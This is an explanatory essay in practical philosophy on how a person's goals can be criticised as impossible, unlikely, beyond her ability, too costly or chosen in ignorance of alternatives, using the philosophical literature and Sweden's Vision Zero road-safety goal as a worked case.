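# How to criticise an agent's goals: impossibility, unlikelihood, lack of ability, excessive cost and ignorance of alternatives

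## What it means to fault a goal without judging its worth

Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it can assess a person's goals as well as her means of achieving them. On a common view, her desires set her goals and reasoning only helps her achieve them. This view holds that no goal is wrong in itself, so nobody can argue her out of a goal by showing that it is wrong to want it.

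People often criticise one another's goals without judging whether the goals are good. They may say that a goal is impossible, that it is rarely achieved, that this person lacks the ability to achieve it, that she would lose more than she gained by pursuing it, or that she chose it before considering alternatives. Nobody needs a theory of the good life to make these points. Whether they are rational criticisms of a goal, or only information about the world, depends partly on what a goal is.

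A goal, or end, is a state of affairs that an agent has set herself to bring about. Suppose Ana, a teacher, has set herself to own a profitable bakery within three years. If she only daydreamed about it, she would have a wish rather than a goal. The bakery is a final end if she wants it for its own sake and not as a means to something else, such as being her own boss. Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about how to achieve the ends one has, without judging whether those ends are worth having in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that philosophers often count as a means anything that may help to bring an end about, whether by causing it, forming part of it, meeting a precondition or preventing an obstacle, even if it offers only a chance of success.

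If Ana wants the bakery only in order to be her own boss, her goal is easy to criticise. Macleod, in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine*, calls such ends "proximate". Even a strict instrumentalist, who otherwise rules out asking whether ends are rational, can ask whether reaching a proximate end would serve the more basic one. If bakery owners spend their days taking orders from landlords and banks, owning a bakery would not make Ana her own boss. A final end is harder to criticise. If Ana wants the bakery for its own sake, there is no more basic end that it could fail to serve.

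### Wishing and deciding

Aristotle gave part of the answer in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he separated wish from choice. By choice he meant roughly what a person decides on after deliberating. People can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, and for things their own efforts could never bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory. But they choose only what they think they could bring about themselves, and anyone who claimed to have chosen something impossible would seem silly.

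In Aristotle's account of deliberation, a doctor takes the end of healing as given and works backwards, asking what would produce health and then what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do. If he comes to a step that is impossible, he gives up the search. Aristotle's example is someone who needs money and can't get it. So although he says in the same chapter that "We deliberate not about ends but about means", deliberating about means can lead someone to stop pursuing an end. Aristotle defines possibility broadly, to include what one's friends could do.

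For Aristotle, we wish for ends and choose means. A goal is therefore closer to a wish that a person is ready to act on than to a bare wish or a single choice, and this readiness to act opens it to criticism. Ana can wish for immortality all her life without making a mistake. But if she sets out to become immortal, she has to choose steps towards it, and there may be none.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks a person can decide to do something she believes to be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his use of a case from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man is certain that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Holton accepts that this may be irrational but maintains that it can happen. If he is right, the impossibility test applies to people who believe their goal is impossible as well as to those who mistakenly think it is possible.

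Impossibility is not the only reason people want things without making them goals. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) lists reasons why people leave many of their wants unpursued: they would like to have the thing without trying for it, they see no chance of getting it, or they want something else more and think they can't have both. Someone who declines to adopt an end because she sees no chance of achieving it, or because she wants something else more, has judged it by her prospects and her other wants without judging its worth. It would be odd if those grounds stopped counting against the end once she adopted it.

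### Hume's two exceptions

The view that reason has no authority over ends is usually named after Hume, who argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can never oppose a passion, by which he meant a desire or an emotion. Something can conflict with truth and reason only if it represents the world and gets it wrong, and a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry no more represents the world than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Hume accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

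Hume did allow that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. In the first, it rests on the supposition that something exists when it does not. In the second, the person acting on it misjudges causes and effects, and so chooses means insufficient for the end. Even then, Hume added, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable, not the passion. In practice, correcting the judgment also changes the desire, since he thought that passions yield as soon as a person sees the error. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent stops longing for it once he is convinced that he is mistaken.

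Much of the five tests comes from those two exceptions. Impossibility fits best, because someone who pursues an impossible state of affairs acts on a false supposition, and any means she picks will be insufficient. Lack of ability fits nearly as well. Ana could be wrong to think she is able to run a profitable bakery, even if she is right that a bakery can turn a profit.

Hume can fault Ana for pursuing an unlikely goal if she overrates her chances, because she has then misjudged causes and effects. If she knows the odds exactly and goes ahead, she has made no false judgement, and he has no grounds for criticism. Excessive cost is harder for him to criticise, because he considered the case and allowed it. He says it is no more contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater. He can fault someone who misjudges what a goal would make her give up, but not someone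 who gives it up knowingly. Ignorance of alternatives raises a different problem. Someone who believes that nothing better is available may believe something false, but someone who has never considered the matter has no belief about it to correct. Richard Brandt and Bernard Williams later addressed this gap by asking what a person would want if she were properly informed.

So Hume's exceptions cover errors of fact, but a person can have every fact right and still fail to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's example of a hotel guest who knows that the building is on fire, knows that the open window is the only escape and intends to live, but sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. Something has plainly gone wrong, even though he has no false belief.

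### Weber on what an end will cost

The German sociologist Max Weber included several of the tests in a single paragraph of his 1904 essay *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*. He was an editor of a journal that claimed to be purely scientific but also set out to criticise legislation, and he needed to explain how it could do both if no empirical science can supply binding ideals.

Weber argued that science can establish which means suit a proposed end, and from that estimate the chances of attaining it with the means available. This estimate lets the scientist criticise the end indirectly, by judging whether setting it makes practical sense in the historical situation or is meaningless under existing conditions. If the end looks attainable, the scientist can also trace what else the means would bring about, and tell the acting person what the end will "cost" in the predictable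 loss of other values. Nearly every goal involves some such loss, so Weber thought that nobody with a sense of responsibility could neglect to weigh the goal against it. John Dewey later went further, arguing that people cannot sensibly value ends apart from the means to them.

The criticism is indirect because the critic never says that the end is bad. Weber also allowed a check on whether a person's ideals are consistent with one another, which can reveal standards she had never spelled out to herself. But he left the decision to her. She weighs the values by her conscience and personal view of the world, and the scientist can only make clear that both acting and doing nothing favour some values over others.

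Weber's subject was social policy, which may be why he doesn't discuss in this paragraph whether a particular person can achieve a goal, or what alternatives she never considered. But unlike Hume, he does treat cost as a separate ground for criticism.

### Take the means or give up the end

Weber assumed that a responsible person who learns what she must sacrifice to achieve her end has to weigh that sacrifice against the end. The usual explanation for why she can't just ignore it is that rationality requires a certain coherence between ends and means, which the singing hotel guest lacks.

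The requirement is harder to state than it looks. In *Against All Reason*, Finlay starts with the crudest version (if you desire an end, and some action is a means to it, you ought to take that action) and then narrows it. The rule must cover only actions that the agent can perform, since some means are beyond human ability. It must cover only means that she believes in, since nobody can fairly blame her for missing one she didn't know about. It must also cover only means that she believes necessary, since she can't take every route at once. The resulting rule is still wrong. Suppose a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and he can get one only by stealing it. The rule implies that he ought to steal it. Finlay observes that people often set ends without appreciating what those ends will require, and that when the necessary means turns out to be unthinkable,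 the reasonable thing is to give up the end. The rule must therefore require the agent either to take the means or to give up the end.

Philosophers call this repair a change of scope. I(E) stands for intending the end E, I(M) for intending the means M, and B for the belief that one will achieve E only if one intends M.

- Narrow scope: if I(E) and B, then rationality requires I(M).
- Wide scope: rationality requires that [if I(E) and B, then I(M)].

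Given I(E) and B, the narrow version requires the agent to intend the means. The wide version forbids only the combination of I(E) and B without I(M), so the agent can satisfy it by intending the means, dropping the end or revising the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow version requires him to intend the killing, while the wide version also allows him to give up his intention to stay in power.

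Facts about means can count against an end because an agent has the option of dropping the end. Suppose Ana wants a profitable bakery within three years, but this depends on a licence that the town has stopped issuing. She can't get the licence, and given the refusal letter, she can't honestly revise her belief about it either. She can only drop the end, even though nobody has criticised bakeries themselves. Excessive cost counts against an end slightly differently. The means is available, but taking it would wreck other things Ana is after, so her other ends give her grounds not to take it.

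A person who pursues an unlikely goal does not violate the requirement if she takes every necessary step towards it. Raz covers her case with a separate principle, that one has reason to adopt and pursue a plan only as long as it is feasible and offers a reasonable chance of success. In his example, a grandson has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island. If a strike grounds today's flights, he still has that reason, but he has no reason to buy a ticket for today. Clinging to a hopeless end is also wasteful. The philosopher Jonathan Way points to the mental resources that a person wastes when she intends an end without intending the means to it, such as the effort of monitoring her progress.

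Giving up an end does not require ceasing to value it. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but comes to believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would achieve it, and so despairs of peace as a project. Demanding that he stop valuing peace would be unreasonable, and perhaps he couldn't. Aristotle's distinction helps explain his position, since a person can give up peace as a goal and still wish for it.

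The requirement also doesn't apply as soon as someone adopts a goal. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a reply to his critics, Raz (2005) points out that a man may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, have no intention about the means, and be perfectly rational. Lacking a plan is not a fault in itself, though Ana, who has three years, has less time to make one.

Finlay and Raz both doubt that these tests rest on a special rule of reason. Finlay argues that no formulation of such a rule is both possible to violate and a fair requirement of reason. Raz thinks that people who neglect the means to their ends suffer from general failings, such as weakness of will or chronic dithering, which can also stop them from adopting ends they believe they should adopt. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, draws a milder conclusion from Raz's cases, keeping the notion of instrumental rationality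 but widening it to cover failures to follow one's own advice about which ends to have. The tests can still apply even if Finlay is right, because a person with desires cares whether her means will work and can respond to the news that they won't.

### Are goals beyond criticism?

As Macleod states it, the opposing view is that an action is rational if it is an effective and economical means to an objective the agent actually has. On this view, the objective itself is not open to question. A convinced instrumentalist might therefore tell the critic not to question Ana's bakery goal.

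The critic needs only Ana's beliefs and her other ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even if all deliberation is about means, it doesn't follow that nobody can criticise an end. Suppose a person's reasons depend entirely on their strongest intrinsic desires, and a smoker whose strongest such desire is for health intends, out of habit, to light up. A critic can still fault what he intends without appealing to the critic's own values.

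This argument works against most instrumentalists, but not against someone who takes Hume literally. If Ana says that she knows the bakery costs her more than it is worth to her and that she wants it anyway, she makes no mistake of fact. The critic has to say that her goal conflicts with her own view of its worth, and that this conflict is a fault. Many philosophers think Hume can't recognise faults of that kind, because they read him as a sceptic about all practical reason. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must also say that the man singing on the windowsill is not irrational, and most people will find that harder to believe than the claim that Ana's conflict is a fault.

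Macleod objects that a means cannot be rational unless its end is. He asks whether anyone would call a sadistic dentist's methods rational just because they are an efficient way to torture patients. The dentist's goal might well pass all five tests. It may be attainable, likely to succeed, within his skill and require little sacrifice in his own view, and he may have adopted it after considering the alternatives. So passing the tests does not show that a goal is worthwhile. If Macleod is right, there is more to ask about the dentist's goal after the tests, whereas if Hume is right, there is not. Even on Macleod's view, a failed test would count against a goal.

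### Beliefs, facts and verdicts

A woman wants to make a gin and tonic from a bottle that she believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate two standards for criticising a goal. Her intention fits her beliefs, so it is not open to belief-relative criticism, which judges a goal by what the agent believes. It is open to fact-relative criticism, which judges a goal by the facts, because she has no reason to mix petrol with tonic and drink it.

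An action can also lead to something valuable and still be a mistake given the agent's beliefs. Sobel describes a person who thinks that something valuable is at place A and something worthless is at place B, when the reverse is true. Through inattention to her own beliefs, she goes to B and finds the valuable thing. Sobel sees nothing strange in having both standards, since belief works in the same way. In one sense people ought to believe what is true, and in another they ought to believe what their evidence supports.

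Aristotle's account of choice is belief-relative, since people choose what they *think* they can bring about, while Hume's exceptions are fact-relative, since they apply when the object does not in fact exist or the means are in fact insufficient. The difference affects what a critic may say to Ana. If her goal fails by her own beliefs, he can call her unreasonable, and she could have worked this out without new evidence. If it fails only by the facts, he should show her the evidence before he calls her unreasonable. There are standards in between, such as what the evidence available to her suggests, and most advisers use one of those because they don't have all the facts either.

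A fault gives the agent a reason to reconsider a goal, but other reasons may outweigh it. Raz uses the term "conclusive reason" only when the reasons for one option defeat all competing reasons, and a failed test does not by itself show that the reasons for dropping a goal are conclusive. He mentions people who would be better off without a goal but can't drop it because pursuing it has left them with obligations to others. Someone who reconsidered every goal at the first sign of a fault would also finish very little, and Raz counts the ability to stick with a conclusion as a mark of good deliberation, along with the ability to re-examine one when appropriate.

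### Five questions for Ana

On her own scale, Ana values a profitable bakery within three years at 100 and everything she will give up in the attempt at 30. Her chance of success is 0.25. The units have no meaning outside her own comparisons. She values success a little more than three times as highly as what she will give up, whatever anyone else thinks of bakeries.

The order of the questions roughly follows Weber, who turned to what an end will cost only once it appeared attainable.

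1. Is the goal possible, in full or at least in part?
2. Is success likely enough to justify trying?
3. Does Ana have the ability to bring it about by her own control and not by luck?
4. Does it cost more, by her own lights, than it is worth to her?
5. Did she adopt it without having thought of an alternative that she would have preferred, or without picturing what attaining it would be like?

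## Is the end possible, or can it at least be approached?

Ana's goal is possible, because other people own profitable bakeries. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, describes the same check for the aims of science, which involves searching the historical record for a case in which someone reached the goal, even by accident. The check doesn't help with goals that nobody has reached, such as a perfectly just society or a country without road deaths. Critics often call these goals impossible, but the word can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own kind of evidence.

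### Logical, physical and practical impossibility

A goal is logically impossible if nothing could fit its description. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, gives the example of designing a transport system that is safer than itself. To reject this goal, a critic only has to show that its description contradicts itself. This requires no knowledge of transport, and no later discovery can make the goal possible.

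Contradictions are harder to spot when they are spread over several requirements. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, imagines a designer who insists that a mousetrap must not harm the mouse or restrict its freedom in any way, but a device that met those conditions would not be a mousetrap. Listing everything a goal requires makes it easier to judge whether the goal is possible. The designer can then drop a requirement and keep the rest.

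A goal is physically impossible if its description is consistent but a law of nature rules it out. The standard example is a perpetual-motion machine, which would do work forever without any supply of energy. To show that a goal is impossible in this sense, a critic needs a well-supported law and an argument that reaching the goal would break it. The criticism is only as strong as the evidence for the law. Past failure is weaker evidence of impossibility. Nobody had made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane before 1903, but no law of nature ruled it out.

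A goal is practically impossible if logic and nature allow it but present conditions don't. Ana would be in this position if her town had stopped issuing the licence she needs. Cíntora's example is a Soviet dissident in the 1950s who struggled for political freedom, knowing that he had practically no chance of getting it. The critic must say what blocks each possible route to the goal and give some reason to think that the obstacles will last as long as the agent has. Ana has three years, so a change of mind by the council in ten years wouldn't help her. The dissident had set no deadline, so a change as late as the dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991 could still have helped him.

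Practical impossibility also has no sharp boundary. *Importance of defining the feasible set*, an essay on economic reasoning about policy, treats feasibility as a matter of degree. If that is right, a critic who calls a goal practically impossible has to say how much time, money and cooperation they are assuming. People often say "impossible" when they mean that a goal would take more than they are willing to give up. That is an objection to the goal's cost, and the agent may be willing to give up more than the critic.

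### Laudan's three charges

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that some goals are irrational because they are utopian. Cíntora explains that Laudan needed this argument because he treated the rules of scientific method as advice about how to get a desired result, so which rules scientists should follow depends on which results they want. A creationist might say that the aim of science is to find theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Given that aim, it would be rational to reject modern geology and the theory of evolution. Laudan wanted to be able to reject some aims, and he found three grounds for doing so.

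A goal is "demonstrably utopian" if nobody could achieve it, given our understanding of logic or the laws of nature. One of Cíntora's examples is certainty about a universal claim, such as a claim about all stars, in a universe too large for anyone to check every one.

A goal is "semantically utopian" if the people who hold it can't say clearly what it is. Laudan's examples were simplicity and elegance, which many scientists want from a theory but few can define.

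A goal is "epistemically utopian" if its supporters can define it but cannot tell whether they have reached it. Laudan counted truth, in the sense of correspondence to the facts, as such a goal.

The supposed fault in each case is that an agent can't use the goal to choose means. This is a good reason to deal with vagueness before possibility. Nobody can say whether "a better society" is possible until someone says what would make society better. But a goal doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Olsson points out that a government can work towards a substantial cut in unemployment without naming a figure, because it knows which direction to take.

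Laudan's objection that we could not recognise success is convincing in some cases. Olsson describes a goal of reducing a pollutant to a level far below what instruments can measure, so nobody could find out whether they had succeeded. The objection is less convincing when the goal is truth. Cíntora asks whether Laudan wants a criterion that never fails, one that everyone accepts, or only a fallible one. Scientists do have fallible signs that a theory is true, and fallible ways of finding out that it is false. In *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, Olsson also uses goal-setting theory to question the claim that truth is not a goal of inquiry.

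Signs of progress towards a goal can matter more than a sign that it has been reached. In another of Olsson's examples, a traveller wants to reach Geneva by the end of the day. He must be able to tell whether the city he ends up in is Geneva, but he also needs to know on the way whether he is heading in the right direction and how far he has to go. Otherwise, he can't tell whether to keep going, change his route or give up.

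The three charges don't rule out the creationist's aim. It is clear, he can check whether a theory agrees with the text, and theories that agree with it can certainly be written. Cíntora observes that even if scientists also had to make their aims consistent with one another, they could still decide to gather data at random or look for false theories. Requiring aims to be possible was not enough to exclude bad ones, so Laudan added that new aims must fit the best existing work in a science.

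### Nozick's prohibition and Cíntora's reply

Robert Nozick went further than Laudan in one respect. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed that a rational person has no desires she knows are impossible to fulfil, and no goals she knows she cannot reach from where she is now by any feasible route, however long.

The condition on desires is hard to accept. It would make a widow irrational for wishing that her husband were still alive, though she makes no mistake about the facts and isn't trying to bring him back. Aristotle was right to exempt wishes from it. The condition on goals is more plausible, because a goal needs steps towards it and the agent knows that there are none. Both conditions apply only when the agent knows that the end is impossible, so they don't cover an inventor who believes that his perpetual-motion machine will work, although his goal is still open to criticism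 in the light of the facts.

Cíntora (2008), in *¿Pueden los ideales ser racionales?*, argues that Laudan and Nozick were both too strict. He notes that Laudan described a utopian goal in one place as a goal that no conceivable action would promote, and in another as a goal that nobody can achieve. Full social justice fits only the second description, because human beings are too weak and short-lived to achieve it but can do things that bring it closer.

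Cíntora accepts that it may be irrational to pursue a goal that one can neither attain nor approach, but he thinks such goals are rare. He defends "ideals", valuable goals that the agent knows she can't attain but can approach without any known limit. Cíntora (2006) defends the same position in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*

Cíntora's main argument is that choosing means rationally requires looking for the best available way to attain a goal or get nearer to it, but doesn't require a guarantee of attaining it. He compares someone who drops an ideal because she can't fully achieve it to a child throwing a tantrum. He grants that Laudan's advice is sound when a goal can only be achieved completely or not at all.

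That exception covers more than it may seem to, because getting closer to a goal isn't always worth anything. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a ravine is useless, and a bakery that almost breaks even still loses money every month. A critic should therefore ask whether the agent can get closer to the goal and whether she would value being closer even if she never reached it. Cíntora's examples pass easily, since a somewhat more just society is better to live in.

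An obvious objection is that the idealist should aim for something close to her ideal that she can attain. Cíntora answers, crediting the philosopher John Worrall, that nobody can say in advance how close is close enough. Someone who wants to know herself can't name the amount of self-knowledge that would satisfy her, so she aims for all of it. This is convincing for self-knowledge but less so for numerical goals. A government can easily set a target for road deaths, though it may find it much harder to explain why it should stop there.

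Cíntora also uses Nozick's own decision theory against him. Nozick thought that an act can have value because of what it symbolises. Struggling for an ideal may therefore be rational because it expresses the kind of person someone wants to be and gives her self-respect. But this argument works equally well for goals that nobody can approach. An inventor might get a great deal of self-respect from forty years' work on a perpetual-motion machine. If symbolic value is enough to justify the inventor's project, Cíntora had no need to distinguish ideals from other impossible goals.

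Cíntora's appeal to common opinion is weaker still. Laudan wrote that we usually regard people as bizarre if they earnestly set out to do what we have strong reasons to think impossible. Cíntora replies that we admire some of them, including Socrates and St Francis, for their idealism. But people can admire someone's courage without thinking he chose his aim well, and Cíntora himself calls the argument somewhat weak.

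Cíntora also discusses Soviet dissidents, whom psychiatrists considered insane because they would not adapt to the conditions they lived in. He thinks Laudan's theory leads to the same verdict. This seems unfair to Laudan, since political freedom breaks no law of logic or nature. Nor would Nozick have to condemn the dissidents, as long as there was some route to freedom, however long. But the example does show the danger of treating a practical impossibility as a physical one. In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens ask what morality might still require of people when the obstacles to justice are plainly insurmountable.

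In *Can What is Impossible to Achieve be an Ideal for Us?*, Vallicella generalises the principle that "ought" implies "can", and argues that whatever is impossible for human beings can't be an ideal for them. His example is the Stoic sage, whom nothing outside his own power can disturb unless he lets it. Vallicella thinks that no human being can achieve this, and points out that even Jesus died in agony like a man. His case would be strong if the ideal were a duty to become a sage, because nobody can have a duty to do what she can't. But someone may try to become more like the sage, and so a little harder to upset, without supposing that she is obliged to become one.

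Agassi (1981), in *On pursuing the unattainable*, argues that attempting the impossible can be rational, though many impossible aims are not reasonable to pursue. His example of a worthwhile aim is the rational unity of mankind, which may well be impossible. Nobody knows whether many other political goals can be attained, so a rule that requires agents to establish this first would exclude them all.

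### Does it help to set the goal?

Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, approach the problem from the purpose of having goals. People usually set a goal because they want to achieve it and think that setting it will help. Edvardsson and Hansson call a goal "achievement-inducing" if it does help, and they count a goal as rational if it does this job well enough. Olsson writes the basic idea as an inequality for an agent S and a goal G:

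P(S attains G | S sets G) > P(S attains G)

The left side is the probability that the agent attains the goal, given that she sets it. The right side is the probability that she attains it when it is still open whether she will set it. That second number is an average of two cases. If q is the probability that she sets the goal, then:

P(attain) = q × P(attain | set) + (1 − q) × P(attain | not set)

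Subtracting this from P(attain | set) gives:

P(attain | set) − P(attain) = (1 − q) × [P(attain | set) − P(attain | not set)]

So as long as q is neither 0 nor 1, the inequality holds exactly when the agent is more likely to attain the goal if she sets it than if she doesn't. Ana has a 0.25 chance of a profitable bakery if she tries. Suppose she has a 0.01 chance if she doesn't, because an aunt might leave her one. Her goal easily satisfies the inequality, but it would also do so if trying raised her chance only from 0.01 to 0.02, so we can't use the inequality to judge whether the attempt is worth making.

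A goal that nobody can attain fails the inequality, since both probabilities are zero. This is the right result for the perpetual-motion machine, but the inequality also excludes world peace if full world peace is unattainable. Olsson therefore revises the inequality to require a rise in the probability that the agent attains the goal at least in part, or at least gets nearer to it.

The revised test is a little too easy to misapply. If road deaths are very likely to fall by at least one next year whatever the government does, setting a goal can hardly raise the probability of some progress, but it might still greatly affect how much progress there is. For goals that can be achieved to different degrees, comparing how much progress the agent can expect with and without the goal is more useful.

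The inequality can also hold when the idea behind it, that setting the goal *causes* success to become more likely, is false. People who already run every day are more likely than others to set themselves the goal of finishing a marathon, and more likely to finish one. The probability of finishing would be higher among those who set the goal even if setting it made no difference to anyone. To find out whether a goal makes success more likely, one has to compare the same agent, or very similar agents, with and without it.

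Olsson's own objection is that the inequality favours trivial goals. If he sets himself the goal of raising his hand, he is almost certain to succeed, while a solid education is much harder to get. He concludes that, by this standard, it would be rational to set trivial goals and dismiss difficult ones. Strictly, the inequality doesn't exclude education, because people who aim at an education are much more likely to get one than people who don't. But it gives nobody a reason to prefer an education to a raised hand, so Olsson's objection still holds. He solves the problem by using the inequality as a tie-breaker. When several goals attract an agent equally on other grounds, she has reason to choose one that she is more likely to achieve if she sets it as a goal.

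The agent's own wants then supply the candidates, and the critic tells her which of them she can do something about.

Edvardsson and Hansson list four properties that help a goal to do its job. The one that concerns what the agent can do is approachability, which means that she can attain the goal at least to some degree. Olsson divides it into three dimensions:

- Closeness is how near to the goal it is possible to come.
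- Certainty is how sure the agent can be of getting nearer.
- Cost is what she has to spend to do so.

A goal can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A perfectly just society may be impossible, yet a government can be fairly certain of getting a little closer to it at modest cost. No one can get any closer to becoming a wizard with true magical powers, so there is no progress whose likelihood or cost could be assessed.

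A goal should also be precise, so that the agent knows what she is aiming at and by when. It should be evaluable, so that she can find out whether she has reached it or how far off she is. And it should be motivating, so that having it makes her want to act. Ana's goal is precise and evaluable, because it has a three-year limit and she can see from her accounts whether she is making a profit.

These properties can conflict. In an example that Olsson takes from Edvardsson and Hansson, a team might aim to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals and another 3 by at least one, and never to lose by more than one. Or it might aim to beat every opponent hands down. The detailed goal is better for planning the season and measuring progress, but the simple one is more likely to motivate the players. A common remedy is to have both kinds of goal, with an ambitious one to inspire people and nearer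 targets to guide their next steps.

### Four objections to utopian goals

Edvardsson Björnberg (2008), in *Utopian Goals*, examines four objections to setting goals that nobody can fully attain. The objections are that such goals are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide it, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. She cautiously defends such goals with counter-arguments that weaken each objection. Work on goal-setting provides several such counter-arguments.

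A goal can be both precise and unattainable. "No road deaths", for example, sets an exact number. Some utopian goals are imprecise, though, such as "a better society". Where a utopian goal is vague about dates or about who must do what, the people responsible can add narrower goals that specify these.

A different complaint is that utopian goals are too far-reaching. The agent may know exactly what she is aiming at and still have no idea what to do now. Interim targets help with this too, provided that reaching them brings the agent closer to the larger goal. Rosencrantz adds that liberty and justice are as unrealistic as any political goal, yet people have used them to guide their actions. For goals with very long time frames, *Cautious utopias (2015)* recommends a compromise in which people believe, without being certain, that the goal is achievable and will stay desirable, and remain ready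 to adjust it if their desires or the facts change.

Whether utopian goals are counterproductive is partly a question of fact. Olsson reports evidence that people work harder and longer for specific, challenging goals than when told just to do their best. But Rosencrantz cites research suggesting that when the gap between a goal and performance becomes too great, people stop trying to close it. So the objection is right about some goals, and a critic of a particular goal needs evidence about the people who are supposed to pursue it. Telling them that they will never finish may discourage them, but it may not if they never expected to finish.

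Rosencrantz mentions two moral worries about aiming at zero road deaths. Officials might use the goal to refuse any trade-off between safety and other things people want, or to justify intrusive measures such as more surveillance of drivers. He answers that neither follows from the goal. This is true, but officials who announce that no death is acceptable will find it awkward to accept some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys. A better reply is that attainable goals can be morally objectionable too. For example, a government that aimed to reduce the number of slaves in its country to five hundred would deserve contempt even though its target was realistic.

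### Sweden's Vision Zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that in the long run nobody should die or be seriously injured as a result of road traffic. When the government asked for comments on the proposal before the vote, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby called it unrealistic because of the resources it would take.

A year without road deaths is logically possible, since the idea contains no contradiction, and it is physically possible too. It is difficult in practice because millions of fallible people use the roads every day. Swedish planners therefore assumed that drivers would keep making mistakes, and tried to design roads and vehicles so that those mistakes would not kill anyone.

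The government soon added an interim target. According to Rosencrantz, annual deaths were to halve from 540 to 270 between 1997 and 2007. By 2005, eight years into the ten-year period, Sweden had cut them by only 100, to 440. In 2007 there were roughly 470 deaths, some 200 more than the target.

The numbers improved later. Sweden aimed for no more than 220 road deaths in 2020, and 204 people died, although that was the first year of the pandemic. *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), published by Trafikanalys, the government agency responsible for Swedish transport statistics, reports that 203 people died in road accidents in 2025, the lowest number since the end of the Second World War. The agency's *Vägtrafikskador 2024* (2025) gives 213 deaths for 2024 and 229 for 2023.

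The fall from 540 to 203 is 62 per cent, but the two figures are not fully comparable because Trafikanalys has systematically excluded suicides since 2010. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), a summary from the Swedish Transport Administration, reports 21 traffic suicides in 2024, fewer than usual. Adding them to that year's 213 deaths would give 234, which is 57 per cent below the 1997 figure. The change in counting therefore accounts for only a small part of the fall.

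Progress has also slowed. There were 203 deaths in 2025, one fewer than in 2020. The current interim target is no more than 133 deaths in 2030, and Trafikverket reports that the 2024 figure was above the path needed to reach it. To meet the target, deaths would have to fall by about 8 per cent every year for five years. This is a reason to ask how much closer to zero Sweden can get by its present methods, though it doesn't prove that the country has reached a limit.

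Critics most often argue that Vision Zero is irrational because it is unrealistic. *Goal-setting and goal-achieving in transport policy*, a thesis that includes Rosencrantz's work on road safety, objects that critics made this argument without an independent account of what makes a goal rational. In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) compared the goal with criteria developed for goals in general and concluded that it is not irrational.

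The goal of zero road deaths is easiest to defend as one that can be approached. Even if some deaths are unavoidable, Sweden could clearly have fewer than 540, and each further death it prevents matters even if the total never reaches zero. The objection that the goal is unrealistic therefore fails unless the critic can show that no further reduction is possible. Elvik's objection that the money might save more lives elsewhere is about cost, and it would also apply to a more modest road-safety goal.

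Vision Zero does less well on the other criteria. Its direction and final number are clear, but it has no deadline, so it can never be too late to achieve it. Rosencrantz worried that Sweden could replace any interim target it missed with an easier one. So far, each new target has set a lower limit on deaths, though Sweden has also given itself more years to reach it.

The goal is also hard to evaluate when deaths and injuries follow different trends. When Rosencrantz was writing, deaths had fallen since 1997, but serious injuries were at about their 1997 level, after being well above it for a long time. Whether Sweden was closer to its goal depends on how many serious injuries count as much as one death. Economists have ways to make that comparison, such as asking what people would pay to avoid each, but the goal doesn't include one.

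Rosencrantz may be right that Vision Zero is rational, but his argument has a gap on motivation. He says it is hard to judge without further observations whether the goal is motivating enough, and he leaves open whether it is so difficult that it has become counterproductive. Yet he concludes that it apparently meets all four criteria at least minimally, and is therefore rational. Two of the three people who judged in favour of Vision Zero in 2007 had also devised the criteria, though that doesn't make their verdict wrong. Their answer to the charge of impossibility is good, because it depends only on the fact that fewer people can die.

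### Did setting the goal save lives?

By Edvardsson and Hansson's own standard, Vision Zero is rational only if Sweden gets closer to zero deaths with the goal than it would without it. Nobody can tell from the Swedish figures whether it does, because there are no figures for what would have happened if Sweden had not set the goal.

Deaths might have fallen anyway as cars became safer and doctors became better at treating injuries. The missed target of 2007 is also hard to interpret. About 470 people died that year instead of 270, but the number might have been higher without the goal. Anyone who cites the later fall as proof that the goal worked, or the poor results of the first ten years as proof that it didn't, should also explain the other result.

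Comparing countries helps only a little, for the same reason as in the marathon example. A government that adopts an ambitious safety goal probably cares more about safety to begin with, so its roads might improve faster than other countries' even if the goal itself did nothing. A zero goal also doesn't guarantee progress. Norway has one too, and MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026) gives preliminary figures of 111 deaths in 2025, up from 87 the year before, though a single bad year is weak evidence when the numbers are this small.

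A more promising approach is to look at decisions that officials would have made differently under another goal. Roundabouts tend to produce more crashes than traffic lights, but fewer people die because cars go through them more slowly. A planner who wants as few crashes as possible therefore has a reason to keep the lights, while one who wants nobody to die has a reason to build the roundabout. Countries that adopted Vision Zero have replaced many traffic lights with roundabouts for this reason, which is evidence that officials used the goal to choose means, even though nobody knows how many of the lives saved since 1997 were saved because of it.

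## How likely must success be?

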